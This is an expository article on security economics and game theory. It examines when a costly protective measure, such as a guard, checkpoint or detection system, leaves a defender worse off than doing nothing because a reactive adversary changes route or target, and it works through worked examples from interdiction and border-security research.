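# When a costly security measure becomes worse than doing nothing because the adversary adapts

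## An intervention, a baseline and an adversary who reacts

Governments, companies and police forces use guards, scanners and patrols to reduce deliberate harm. The *defender* decides whether to take such a measure and bears the losses from attacks. The *adversary* attacks, smuggles or infiltrates, and chooses how. He can notice the measure and change his plan, for instance by taking another road or picking a less protected building. The new plan may do so much damage that the defender would have been better off without the measure. Economists, operations researchers and criminologists have studied when this happens, mostly using decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose).

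An *intervention* is a protective measure that the defender may take at some cost. *Doing nothing* means adding no new measure and no new cost, so existing protection stays in place, as do the losses it fails to prevent. *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* (Ramiah, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies how a state might stop an enemy agent from infiltrating through one of its ports. It includes doing nothing among the defender's options and scores it the same way as the others. This guards against the common mistake of asking whether a measure stopped anybody but not what would have happened otherwise.

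What follows compares options by their *expected loss*, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability, plus the cost of the intervention. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 500, and no other loss is possible. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 50. A measure that costs 20 and halves the chance of the attack has an expected loss of 25 plus 20, or 45, which is slightly better. In Bier's (2005) *Choosing What to Protect*, a study of how to divide protection among possible targets, the defender minimises this same sum when there is no fixed budget. Calculating it requires expressing harm and cost in one unit, which is hard when the harm is to people.

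### Who moves first, and who sees what

Engineers assessing the risk to a power plant or a bridge can treat a hazard such as an earthquake as given, because strengthening the structure does not change the probability of an earthquake. Terrorism analysts borrowed this method, including a formula in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage if it does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the probability of an attack depends on what the defender does and what the attacker knows about it. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. He carries out the third,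 so the two ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

A *fixed adversary* chooses the same route, target or method with and without the intervention. He may not know about the new guard, or he may have no other way in. A *reactive adversary* may learn of the intervention and then choose again. The defender's best strategy depends on which kind she faces. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) studies where to place sensors on the paths into a site. If the flow of contraband on each path is fixed, the defender tries to catch as much as possible in total. If the smuggler can see the sensors and pick the path with the lowest chance of detection, the defender instead tries to raise the detection rate on the weakest path. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) also finds that the best way to spend a limited budget differs between the two cases. Against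 chance alone, the defender should concentrate the budget on priority sites.

In most models of the reactive case, the defender acts or does nothing, and the adversary sees her choice before making his own. Game theorists call the defender the leader and the adversary the follower. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) presents about the simplest version, in which the defender splits a budget between two sites and the attacker, having seen the split, strikes where her expected loss is greatest.

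That attacker is *purely opposed* to the defender, or in the language of game theory the game is *zero-sum*: whatever one gains the other loses, so the two rank all outcomes in opposite order. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, make the assumption in an example about a city's subway. Terrorists send teams to a certain number of stations, the city has too few teams to protect every station, and both sides put the same value on each one. The city's problem is then to choose the defence that makes the attackers' best reply as small as possible,

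min over defences of ( max over attacks of the damage ).

They argue that it is prudent to assume a well-informed attacker, since an attacker who knows less can do no more harm than the model allows for. The assumption that an attacker wants only to hurt the defender is much weaker as a claim about real attackers. Bier calls it unrealistic, because a target may appeal to an attacker for its propaganda value or because it is easy to hit, regardless of the damage to the defender. This assumption is still the natural place to start, since such an attacker is the easiest kind to predict.

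### Two routes

An adversary has two ways in. If he uses route A, the defender loses 100, and if he uses route B, she loses 80. Their interests are completely opposed, so he uses A. She can post a guard on A at a cost of 30, which reduces her loss on that route to 20. She has no guard for B.

If she does nothing, she loses 100. If she posts the guard and he keeps to A, she loses 20 and has paid 30, which makes 50, and the guard looks like an excellent purchase. If he learns of the guard he compares 20 on route A with 80 on route B and moves to B. She then loses 80 and has still paid 30, which makes 110. In the form of the subway problem, with the cost added, her choice is

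min { 100, 30 + max(20, 80) } = min { 100, 110 } = 100,

and the smaller number belongs to doing nothing.

This is a *reversal*, meaning that the intervention is better than doing nothing against a fixed adversary but worse against a reactive one. Because of the guard, nobody uses route A any more and the damage has fallen from 100 to 80, but the defender paid 30 for that reduction of 20.

Losses on route B go up only because the adversary now goes there. The guard did not make the route itself more dangerous. The two routes are independent in the sense Powell (2007) uses in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, meaning that resources protecting one site have no effect on any other.

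### Cost, direct effect and adaptation effect

It helps to split the change in expected loss into parts, because people who disagree about an intervention often disagree about only one of them. Write *c* for the cost of the intervention and D(*d*, *r*) for the expected damage when the defender has made choice *d* (0 for doing nothing, 1 for the intervention) and the adversary follows plan *r*. Let *r*₀ be the plan he follows if she does nothing and *r*₁ the plan he follows if she intervenes. Then

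change in expected loss = *c* + [D(1, *r*₀) − D(0, *r*₀)] + [D(1, *r*₁) − D(1, *r*₀)].

The first bracket is the *direct effect*, the change in damage if the adversary kept to his old plan. The second is the *adaptation effect*, the further change that his new choice causes. For the guard on route A,

30 + (20 − 100) + (80 − 20) = 30 − 80 + 60 = +10,

and the plus sign means that the defender is 10 worse off than if she had done nothing.

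The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the adversary wants. D(1, *r*₀) appears once with each sign and cancels, so the total depends only on the cost, the damage before and the damage after. In the example, D(1, *r*₀) is 20, the damage if the adversary does not react to the guard. If he does react, nobody observes that number. An official who looks at the records sees damage of 100 before and 80 after, and cannot directly tell a weak guard from a strong guard that made the adversary move. The direct effect therefore usually has to be estimated from a model or a comparison.

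Against a fixed adversary, the guard is worth 80 − 30 = 50 to the defender. It becomes worse than doing nothing once the adaptation effect exceeds 50, even if that effect is well below 80.

The adaptation effect can also be negative, in which case the adversary's reaction helps the defender. Suppose he sees the guard on A, finds route B too much trouble, and stays at home. Damage is zero, the adaptation effect is 0 − 20 = −20, and her expected loss is the 30 she paid for the guard, compared with 50 against the fixed adversary.

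### Moving elsewhere and giving up

*Displacement* means that the adversary switches to another route, target, time or method. *Defining Displacement*, a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms, in which an offender changes the time, the place, the type of target, the tactics or the kind of crime. From here on, *deterrence* means that the adversary gives up the attack altogether.

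In everyday speech, an official may say that a guard deterred an attack on A when she knows only that no attack happened there, not whether the attacker gave up or moved to B. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, use the term "risk transfer" for the possibility that successful deterrence at one target raises the danger at another, which the defender may value highly. In the example, the defender loses 110 if the attacker moves to B and 30 if he gives up, a difference of 80.

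Which of the two happens depends partly on how much the adversary wants what he is after. *The Evidence on Displacement*, also from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, says that a casual shoplifter whose local supermarket improves its security is unlikely to travel to a distant one to steal the odd item. A career criminal or an addict is more likely to look for another opportunity, but finding one takes time, and he commits fewer crimes in the meantime.

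Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the one it replaces, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. The adversary's move from A to B is benign in this sense, because he does 80 of damage instead of 100. But the defender is still worse off once the cost of her measure is included, which these terms leave out.

### Reduced, cancelled and reversed gains

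A reaction that takes away part of the benefit is a different thing from one that takes away all of it, and neither is the same as one that leaves the defender worse off than before. The two routes can produce all of these outcomes. Let *k* be the probability that the adversary learns of the guard in time to change his route. If he does not learn, he walks into the guard on A. The defender's expected loss is then

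30 + (1 − *k*) × 20 + *k* × 80 = 50 + 60*k*.

| Chance that he learns (*k*) | Cost | Direct effect | Adaptation effect | Expected loss | Compared with doing nothing (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −80 | 0 | 50 | full gain of 50 |
| 1/2 | 30 | −80 | +30 | 80 | gain reduced to 20 |
| 5/6 | 30 | −80 | +50 | 100 | gain cancelled |
| 1 | 30 | −80 | +60 | 110 | gain reversed, 10 worse |

The defender should regret the guard only in the last row. In the second row, she should post it even though she expects the adversary to change his route half the time. The extent of displacement alone also doesn't determine whether she should post the guard. If he is certain to learn and certain to move, a guard that costs 10 still leaves her at 90, which is better than 100.

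People arguing about displacement often overlook these distinctions. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011), a study of police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, rejects the common view that displacement is inevitable, leaves no net reduction in crime and is a bad outcome. It reproduces a scale by the criminologists Bowers and Johnson that makes these distinctions. The scale divides the change in crime in the area around a police operation by the change in the area that the police targeted, with each change measured against a control area elsewhere. When the operation has cut crime in the target area, a quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than the operation removed. A quotient near −1 means that displacement cancelled roughly all of the reduction, and one below −1 means that the operation was worse than doing nothing.

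The scale counts crimes but not the cost of the police. On the two routes, with the adversary certain to learn, losses on B rise by 80 and losses on A fall by 100, so the quotient is −0.8 and the guard appears to have done some good. But the guard costs 30, which turns the net gain of 20 into a loss of 10. The same omission matters in an illustration from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in which a response prevents 100 crimes in one area but 50 more occur in another, for a net reduction of 50. The response is better than doing nothing only if it cost less than the harm those 50 crimes would have caused.

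### Where opinions divide

Writers disagree about whether a free intervention can be worse than doing nothing. Some hold that only the cost can make an intervention worse, based on a proof that free protection cannot hurt against a purely opposed adversary. The example is consistent with this view, since a free guard would reduce the defender's loss from 100 to 80. Others hold that even a free intervention can backfire. In a model with three ports, Ramiah and colleagues find that tighter checks at one port can send an agent to another where the state is less likely to catch him.

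The result then depends largely on who the adversary and the defenders are. An adversary who values targets differently from the defender may ignore the one whose loss would hurt the defender most, until protection elsewhere sends him to it. When each owner protects only his own site, none has a reason to consider the attacks he diverts to his neighbours.

A third view treats adaptation as a reason to intervene. An adversary who has to change plans settles for one he liked less, and he may spend time and money on the change. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, looks for the benefit of security measures in such losses to the attacker. Bier even suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign that a defence is working.

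Other writers accept that reversals happen and blame the way the defender protects herself. In the example, they think her mistake is posting one visible guard on one of two routes. They would have her either hide the guard, which reduces her loss to 50 as long as the adversary does not find out, or protect both routes at once.

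## The view that only its cost can make an intervention worse than nothing

Operations researchers who model attack and smuggling often assume that the defender's and adversary's interests are purely opposed. On that assumption, they can prove that a free protective measure never leaves the defender worse off, because the adversary's reaction can at most cancel its benefit. If a measure does leave her worse off than doing nothing, its cost must therefore exceed whatever benefit remains after the adversary reacts. Cost here means everything the measure takes from her apart from the damage the adversary does, including delays to lawful traffic at a checkpoint.

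### Why a free measure cannot hurt

D(0, *r*) and D(1, *r*) are again the damage from plan *r* without and with the measure, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the adversary's plans in those two cases. Suppose that the measure makes no plan more damaging and gives him no plan that he did not already have. Because he is purely opposed to her, *r*₀ is the plan that hurts her most when she does nothing. Then

D(1, *r*₁) ≤ D(0, *r*₁) ≤ D(0, *r*₀).

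The left-hand inequality holds because the measure makes no plan more damaging, including *r*₁, the one he switches to. The right-hand inequality holds because *r*₁ was already open to him before the measure, and *r*₀ was the most damaging plan he had. So the damage after the measure is no greater than the damage before it, just as the largest number in a list cannot go up if some numbers fall, none rise and no new ones are added. For the guard on route A, the three numbers are 80, 80 and 100.

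The adaptation effect can therefore at most cancel the direct effect. The guard on A had a direct effect of −80, so the adversary's move could have added up to 80 in damage. It added 60, because an attack on route B does less damage than one on an unguarded route A.

Game theorists call this property monotonicity. Vilkas (1963), in *Axiomatic Definition of the Value of a Matrix Game*, made it one of four axioms that together determine the *value* of a zero-sum game, which is what one side can expect to win from the other when both play their best. Carpente, García-Jurado and colleagues (2003), in *Values for Strategic Games in Which Players Cooperate*, also consider what happens when a player loses an option, as an adversary does when a defender closes a road. The player cannot gain from this, because the maximum over a smaller set is never larger. Carpente and colleagues find that monotonicity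 holds whether or not the players can choose at random, so the result also covers a defender who varies her patrols unpredictably and an adversary who must choose without seeing them.

Under another of Vilkas's axioms, the value of the game stays the same if a player loses an option that was never better for him than his others. A guard on route B alone, for example, achieves nothing, because the adversary was going to use A anyway and the defender still loses 100. The guard does no harm if it is free, but if it costs 1, she is worse off by 1.

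### The highest price worth paying

Let M₀ be the damage from the adversary's best plan if the defender does nothing, and M₁ the damage from his best plan if she intervenes. She loses M₀ in one case and *c* + M₁ in the other, so the intervention is worse than doing nothing exactly when

*c* > M₀ − M₁.

The most worth paying for a measure is the amount by which it reduces the damage the adversary can do with his best option. In the two-route example, that damage is M₀ = 100 without the guard. With the guard, it is M₁, the larger of 80 and whatever damage he can still do on route A. Once the guard has reduced the damage on A to 80, strengthening it adds nothing, because he can still do 80 on route B.

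| Damage on A with the guard | Highest price worth paying, fixed adversary | Highest price worth paying, reactive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 |

A reversal happens when the price lies between a row's two figures. The guard in the original example reduces the damage on A to 20, so any price between 20 and 80, including its actual price of 30, produces a reversal. A weak guard that only reduces the damage on A to 90 cannot produce a reversal, because both figures are 10. If the two routes were equally damaging, a guard on A alone would be worth nothing against a reactive adversary, so any price would be too high.

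The defender may do better by buying only part of the guard. Suppose she can buy protection in smaller amounts at the same rate, so that a reduction of 80 costs 30 and a reduction of 20 costs 7.50. A quarter of the guard lowers the loss from an attack on A to 80, the same as on B. Her total loss is then 87.50, compared with 100 if she does nothing and 110 if she buys the full guard. To reduce her loss further, she would have to protect both routes at once.

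If the adversary is purely opposed and reactive, an official deciding whether to buy a guard should ask how much damage the adversary could do with his next-best plan before asking the usual question of how well the guard works.

### Interdiction as a two-level problem

Researchers have worked out this reasoning in most detail for *interdiction*, which means blocking or degrading parts of a network that an adversary uses to move goods or people. In Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), an enemy tries to move as much as possible through a network whose links have limited capacity. An interdictor, who is the defender in the terms used here, has the resources to block only some of the links. She wants the enemy's maximum to be as small as possible:

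min over sets of blocked links ( max over shipments of the amount moved ).

This is a two-level optimisation problem. For each set of links she might block, the defender has to work out the enemy's best shipment through the remaining links. She then picks the set that makes this shipment smallest. Blocking the route he uses now does not solve the problem.

In another version, the adversary wants to get through quickly and the defender wants to make his fastest trip as long as possible. Suppose a smuggler can choose between trips of 4, 5 and 9 days, and the defender can put a roadblock on one of them. He takes the 4-day trip unless she blocks it, in which case he takes the 5-day trip. The best roadblock delays him by one day, so if a day's delay is worth 10 to her, she should pay no more than 10 for it.

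Suppose the roadblock adds ten days to the 4-day trip. An analyst who assumed the smuggler would not change routes would credit it with ten days of delay. That is ten times the actual delay, because the smuggler would take the 5-day trip instead. Geography can also help the defender. If the 4-day and 5-day trips cross the same bridge, closing it forces the smuggler onto the 9-day trip and delays him by five days.

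When the defender can divide her effort into small amounts, the best plan tends to make several routes equally good for the adversary, as the quarter-strength guard made A and B equally damaging. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) credits this result to Fulkerson and Harding, who showed in 1977 how to make the shortest route through a network as long as possible on a given budget.

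Large networks are much harder to analyse than three trips. If the defender can block only a few links, a computer can try every combination. But in general, choosing the best links to block is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. According to *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026), this holds even if no permitted blocking cuts the traveller off completely. Planners may therefore use rules of thumb, and an obvious one is to protect whatever the adversary would attack today.

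Brown and colleagues tested that rule on a model of an electricity grid with 69 power lines. The defender protects up to eight lines, attackers who know which ones are protected cut four others, and the operator then reroutes power as well as possible. With no protection, the worst attack causes losses of $915,023 an hour. The best protection plan reduces this to $421,028, and it covers only two of the four lines that the attackers would cut if none were protected. Covering all four, and placing the remaining protection as well as possible, leads to losses of $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than under the best plan.

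Both plans are better than doing nothing if they are cheap enough. The best plan reduces the loss by $493,995 an hour. If the attack were certain to happen and last ten hours, the plan would be worth buying at any price below about $4.9 million. The grid is a standard test system with simplified rules, so these figures do not describe a real utility.

### When a network is not worth defending

Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, ask which sites in a network a defender should protect when each one costs the same to protect. The adversary sees her choice and then decides which sites to attack, paying a cost for each. An attack always destroys an unprotected site and never a protected one. They assume that a large connected group of sites is worth more than the same sites split into smaller groups, so the adversary gains most by destroying a site that holds others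 together.

In their simplest example, a central site is linked to three outer ones, and a connected group of *x* sites is worth *x*² to the defender. The whole network is worth 16, and if the adversary destroys the centre, the three isolated sites left over are worth 3. Protection costs 3.5 per site. Suppose an attack costs the adversary 4 per site. The defender then has these choices:

- If she protects nothing, he destroys the centre and she keeps 3.
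- If she protects the centre for 3.5, he destroys two of the outer sites and she keeps a pair worth 4. She has gained 1 and paid 3.5.
- If she protects everything for 14, she keeps all 16. She has gained 13 and paid 14.

Protecting the centre and one or two outer sites is no better. She does best to protect nothing, even though she knows that the adversary will destroy the centre and she will lose 13 of her 16.

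What she should protect depends on the price of an attack. Above 13, no attack is worthwhile for him, so she should protect nothing. Between 5 and 13, she should protect the centre, because destroying the outer sites one after another is too expensive for him. Between 1 and 5, she should again protect nothing. Below 1, he would destroy the whole network, so she should protect all of it. As attacks get cheaper, the amount she should spend therefore rises, falls back to zero, and then rises again.

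Dziubiński and Goyal also show that if every site is linked to every other, the defender should protect all of them or none. With four such sites and an attack price of 4, the adversary destroys two if the defender protects none. If she protects one or two, he destroys two of the others, so she loses as many sites as she would have without protection and has also paid for it.

Their adversary is not completely opposed to the defender, since he cares about the cost of his attacks and she does not. This matters when an attack costs 2. If the centre is unprotected, he destroys it and stops, because each remaining site is isolated and worth only 1, so she keeps 3. If somebody protected the centre for free, he would destroy all three outer sites and leave her with 1, so the free protection would make her worse off. Dziubiński and Goyal use the term "queen sacrifice" for deliberately leaving a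 key site exposed.

### What the proof assumes

The proof that free protection cannot hurt rests on four assumptions:

- The parties have opposed aims, so the plan that is worst for the defender is also the one the adversary likes best.
- The adversary is already choosing well before the defender acts. If he has been following a poor plan out of habit, a new measure may prompt him to look for a better one.
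- The measure gives him no new option and makes no existing option more damaging, as it might if it created a crowd at a checkpoint.
- There is one defender, and she counts all the losses, including those on routes she does not guard.

The proof needs the two assumptions about the adversary only for the right-hand inequality, which requires that he was already doing as much damage as he could when the defender did nothing. If he was, then after she intervenes he may choose badly, misunderstand the guard or change his aims entirely, and the damage still cannot exceed D(0, *r*₀).

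This is why an analyst has to score doing nothing against the same alert adversary as the intervention. Suppose the adversary has always used route B, where the damage is 80, and a free but weak guard would reduce the damage on route A from 100 to 90. The analyst takes the loss from doing nothing, 80, from the records, but assumes that an alert adversary would respond to the guard by choosing A, for a loss of 90. The guard then seems to raise the loss by 10, but only because the analyst assumed an alert adversary in one case and not the other. Against an alert adversary in both cases, the guard reduces the loss from 100 to 90. The harm would be real if the adversary had been using B out of habit and the guard drew his attention to A.

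Brown and colleagues avoid this mistake by including a case with no defence and letting the attacker choose his best plan there too. In their study of part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil, an attacker who faces no defence can stop all output by destroying the two storage sites. If the defender protects a core of critical components, the attacker has to destroy at least seven others before output falls below half.

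They analyze the border around Yuma, Arizona, in the same way. With no new security, an infiltrator who picks his best route goes through downtown Yuma and has a 4% chance of being detected. The planners add a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road, all of which he can see. His best route now has a 7% chance of detection, and a second checkpoint raises this to 11%. If each undetected entry cost the defender 1,000, the first package would be worth at most 30 per attempt, and the second checkpoint at most another 40. Brown and colleagues doubt the absolute probabilities but find the comparison between them plausible, so the ranking of the options is more reliable than any value calculated from the probabilities.

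## The view that even a free intervention can backfire

The proof that free protection cannot hurt the defender applies when the adversary was already doing as much damage as he could. In the three-port model of Ramiah and colleagues, he may have been heading for a port where the defender would probably have caught him, so tighter checks there can divert him and leave her worse off, even if they are free.

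### Three ports

A hostile state wants to get an agent into the country through one of three ports. He heads for them with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, and the defender detects him there with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. If she does nothing, her chance of detecting him is

*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + *q*₃*p*₃.

She can install a system at port 1 that detects every agent who tries to enter there. If he cannot learn of it, the first term rises from *q*₁*p*₁ to *q*₁ and the others stay the same, so she gains

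*q*₁(1 − *p*₁).

This is never negative, so she should always take the system if it is free and he cannot find out about it.

Now let *k* be the probability that an agent heading for port 1 learns of the system in time and switches to another port, and let *m* be her chance of detecting him after the switch. She used to detect such an agent with probability *p*₁. She now detects him with probability *m* if he has learned of the system, and with certainty if he has not. Her overall chance of detecting him therefore changes by

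*q*₁[*k* · *m* + (1 − *k*) − *p*₁].

Suppose that half of all agents head for port 1 and a quarter for each of the other two, and that the detection rates at ports 1, 2 and 3 are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 without the system. Agents who switch are equally likely to choose port 2 or port 3, so *m* is 0.2. If the defender does nothing, she detects 40% of agents. If she installs the system and the agents are unaware of it, she detects 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If nine in ten of the agents heading for port 1 learn of it and switch, she detects only 24%, a loss of 16 points compared with doing nothing.

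If each undetected entry causes her a loss of 1, the direct effect of the system is −0.20 and the adaptation effect is +0.36. In the two-route example, the adversary's move could at most cancel the guard's direct effect. Here the adversary's adaptation adds almost twice as much damage as the system would have prevented.

The gain turns into a loss when *k* exceeds

(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *m*),

which is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The top of the fraction is what she gains from each port-1 agent if they all stay, and the bottom is what she gives up each time one of them leaves. The share of agents who use port 1 is not in the formula. It affects how much she gains or loses but not which of the two happens.

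The threshold does depend on where the agents go:

| Where a warned agent goes | Detection after the switch (*m*) | System backfires if *k* exceeds | Change in detection at *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always port 2 | 0.1 | 0.44 | −0.205 |
| Port 2 or 3, equally likely | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.160 |
| Always port 3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | −0.115 |
| A port as strict as port 1 used to be | 0.6 | never | +0.020 |

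To fill in the second column, the defender needs to know which ports an agent could still reach after hearing the news, and the record of past entries does not contain this. An agent who wants only to get in chooses the port he is most likely to both reach and pass through. At these rates, he passes through port 2 with probability 0.9 and port 3 with probability 0.7, so he picks port 2 unless he is at least 29% more likely to reach port 3.

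Ramiah and colleagues find that intervening is a mistake when *p*₁ and *k* are close to 1 and the other two detection rates are close to 0. The system then adds almost nothing at port 1, which already detects nearly every agent, but it drives agents to ports with hardly any security. If port 1 detects 95% of agents and the others 5%, the system backfires once *k* exceeds about 0.05.

A smaller improvement in detection can backfire at a lower *k*. If the new system raises detection at port 1 from 0.6 to only 0.8, and warned agents still leave, it backfires once *k* exceeds one third. Any cost also lowers the threshold. If the perfect system costs a tenth of the loss from one undetected entry, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

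The danger disappears if the adversary has no way around the intervention. *A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries* (Ramiah, Hastie and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to plots made up of preparatory phases, all of which the adversary must complete before he can attack. If the defender can put a perfect system on a phase with no substitute, an adversary who knows about it can only run into it or give up, so his knowing does her no harm.

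### Why he was using the stricter port

Since *k* cannot exceed 1, the system can backfire only if *p*₁ is greater than *m*, meaning that the agent was heading for a port with a higher detection rate than the ones he switches to. An agent who knew the rates and wanted only to get in would have gone to port 2 from the start, and a system at port 1 would have made no difference.

Ramiah and colleagues assume that the adversary wants only to get in. They also find it plausible that he knows the detection rates at ports 2 and 3, because he can test them as they are now. But if he can test those two, he could presumably have tested port 1 too. For the model to describe a real agent, there must be a reason he was heading to port 1.

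The smuggler may not know the detection rates. *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies* (Thompson, 2021) compares models of smugglers' decisions with records of smuggling. An amateur smuggler of nuclear material may know only what the news reports about border detectors. A large drug trafficking organisation may observe tens of thousands of crossings a year and is unlikely to underestimate the true detection rate by more than about 15%. Ignorance could therefore explain why a lone smuggler uses the wrong port, but it is a poor explanation when a large trafficking organisation does so.

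Another difficulty with this explanation is that an agent who knows so little about port 1 may not hear about the new system either. The model works only if he is badly informed about the old detection rates and well informed about the change. This is possible if the system is too large to miss, or if the defender announces it, in which case her own publicity causes the harm.

Other researchers also treat the adversary's ignorance as useful to the defender. Bailey and Bayrak (2008), in *Shortest Path Network Interdiction with Asymmetric Information*, found that a defender who blocks roads does better when she and the evader have different information about the network than when they have the same information. A measure that teaches the evader something can reduce that advantage.

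Habit is another possible reason. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024), a paper on models of criminal plots, assumes that suspects never depart from their usual method unless they can foresee a police intervention.

A made-up road network in Salmerón (2012), *Deception Tactics for Network Interdiction*, illustrates how much such a habit can help the defender. Three attackers carry threats valued at 20, 30 and 50, and the defender sets up three visible checkpoints. Attackers who plan around the checkpoints get an expected 70.6 of the total 100 through, while attackers who ignore them and take the shortest route get only 62.3 through. If something made the second kind of attacker start planning around the checkpoints, the expected threat value getting through would rise by 8.3.

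Suppose instead that attackers on the same network start out on their best routes. With no checkpoints, they then get 78.3 through. One of Salmerón's plans adds two decoys, which look more effective than they are, and the defender expects the plan to reduce the figure to 62.6. If the attackers see through the decoys, the figure returns to 78.3 and the defender has gained nothing. It goes no higher, in line with the proof, because the attackers had no better routes to discover.

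The third possible reason is the cost of travel, which can have this effect even if the agent makes no mistake. Suppose that getting in is worth 1 to him and that travelling to another port reduces his payoff by *t*. Port 1 is worth 0.4 to him, since he gets through four times in ten, and the other ports are worth 0.8 − *t*. He goes to port 1 if *t* is more than 0.4. Once he learns of the system, port 1 is worth nothing to him, and he travels if *t* is less than 0.8. If *t* is between 0.4 and 0.8, he therefore switches ports when he learns of the system. Both choices are the best available to him, but the defender's chance of detecting him falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

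None of this refutes the monotonicity proof. The proof assumes that the adversary was already choosing well, which fails when he acts from ignorance or habit. It also assumes that his aims and the defender's are opposed, which fails when he has travel costs, since she gains nothing from the trouble he takes. People who accept both the proof and the three-port model may still disagree about whether real adversaries leave easy options unused, which is an empirical question.

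The two results fit together in one formula. Suppose that an agent heading for port 1 might have found out about the better ports anyway, with probability *w*, even if the defender had done nothing. Let *k* now be the probability that he leaves port 1 for any reason once the system is there. The system then backfires if *k* exceeds

[1 − *p*₁ + *w*(*p*₁ − *m*)] / (1 − *m*) = 0.5 + 0.5*w*.

The threshold is 0.5, as before, if he would never have found out, and 0.75 if he had an even chance of finding out. If he was certain to find out, it is 1, so the system cannot backfire, which is the result of the proof. An official who worries about driving agents to weaker ports should therefore ask how long those ports would have stayed unnoticed if she had left port 1 alone.

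### Counting captures or counting entries

So far every agent has tried to enter somewhere, so one more capture has always meant one fewer successful entry. That stops being true if some agents give up. Keep *k* at 0.9 and let some of the warned agents go home:

| Warned agents who give up | Change in captures | Change in successful entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.160 | +0.160 |
| A quarter | −0.183 | +0.070 |
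| Half | −0.205 | −0.020 |
| All | −0.250 | −0.200 |

As more of the warned agents give up, the system looks worse to a defender who counts captures and better to one who counts entries. If half of them give up, the system reduces captures by 0.205 and successful entries by 0.02 for each agent the enemy planned to send. It reduces entries only if more than about 44% of the warned agents give up.

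It is doubtful that agents would give up, for the same reasons as before. Ramiah and colleagues observe that an agent who abandons the mission must place some value on avoiding capture. Let *v* be the weight he puts on getting in and 1 − *v* the weight he puts on staying free. If he tries to enter at a port with detection rate *m*, he achieves both aims with probability 1 − *m* and neither otherwise, so the attempt is worth 1 − *m*. Giving up is worth 1 − *v*, so he gives up if *v* is less than *m*.

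An agent who knew that port 1 detected 60% of agents and headed there anyway must have a *v* above 0.6, so a 20% detection rate at the next port would not make him give up. A perceived risk of 20% would probably also deter few nuclear smugglers, since Thompson roughly estimates that they start giving up at around 40%, provided that the inspection following an alarm is effective enough.

Travel costs can make an informed agent give up. In the earlier example, he goes home if *t* is more than 0.8. If the agents who use port 1 have travel costs spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.2, half of them go home when they learn of the system, and the third row of the table applies.

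A defender can measure her success by how many agents she detects or by how many get in. When Ramiah and colleagues extend their model to many days, they count detections. Official reports often use the same measure. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, credited Border Patrol checkpoints with over a third of the patrol's drug seizures. Researchers who model border security tend to count entries instead. Wein, Liu and Motskin, in *Analyzing the Homeland Security of the U.S.-Mexico Border*, look for the enforcement policy that minimizes a terrorist's chance of getting in, and they allow for people deciding whether to cross based on their chance of success. Sullivan, Morton and colleagues (2014), in *Securing a border under asymmetric information*, place radiation sensors to reduce a smuggler's best chance of crossing undetected.

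Entries are the better measure if the harm comes from agents who get through, but they are much harder to count. According to Thompson, officers at land crossings on the US border with Mexico seize some 15,000 loads of drugs a year, an estimated 10 to 20% of the traffic. That would mean 60,000 to 135,000 loads get through. Seizures could change by a few thousand whether entries rose or fell.

Captures can also be valuable in themselves. A captured agent may reveal who sent him, and unlike an agent who went home, he cannot try again next month. Suppose the defender counts a successful entry as a loss of 1 and a capture as a gain of *b*. If half of the warned agents give up, the system is better than doing nothing only if 0.205*b* is less than 0.02, so *b* has to be less than about a tenth. In that example, even a defender who cares mostly about entries may therefore do better without the system.

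### When the secret lasts for a while

A new system may be secret at first and become known later. In the many-day version, the adversary sends up to one agent a day and the defender keeps the system running for a fixed period. Once the adversary discovers the system, he knows about it for good. Suppose he sends an agent every day, nobody gives up and the other numbers are as before. On a day when the system is secret, the defender gains 0.2 detections. On a day when he knows about it, every agent who would have used port 1 goes elsewhere, and she loses 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 detections.

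Because the two amounts are equal, she breaks even if the system stays secret for half of the period on average. Let *h* be the chance that he discovers it on any given day, with his reaction starting the day after. Over *N* days the expected number of secret days is

[1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*] / *h*,

and this has to be at least *N*/2. For ten days, the break-even value of *h* is about 0.17. If the daily chance is 0.1, she detects about 0.6 more agents over the ten days than if she had done nothing, and if it is 0.3 she detects about 0.7 fewer.

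| Length of the operation | Break-even chance of discovery per day |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 |
| 5 days | 0.36 |
| 10 days | 0.17 |
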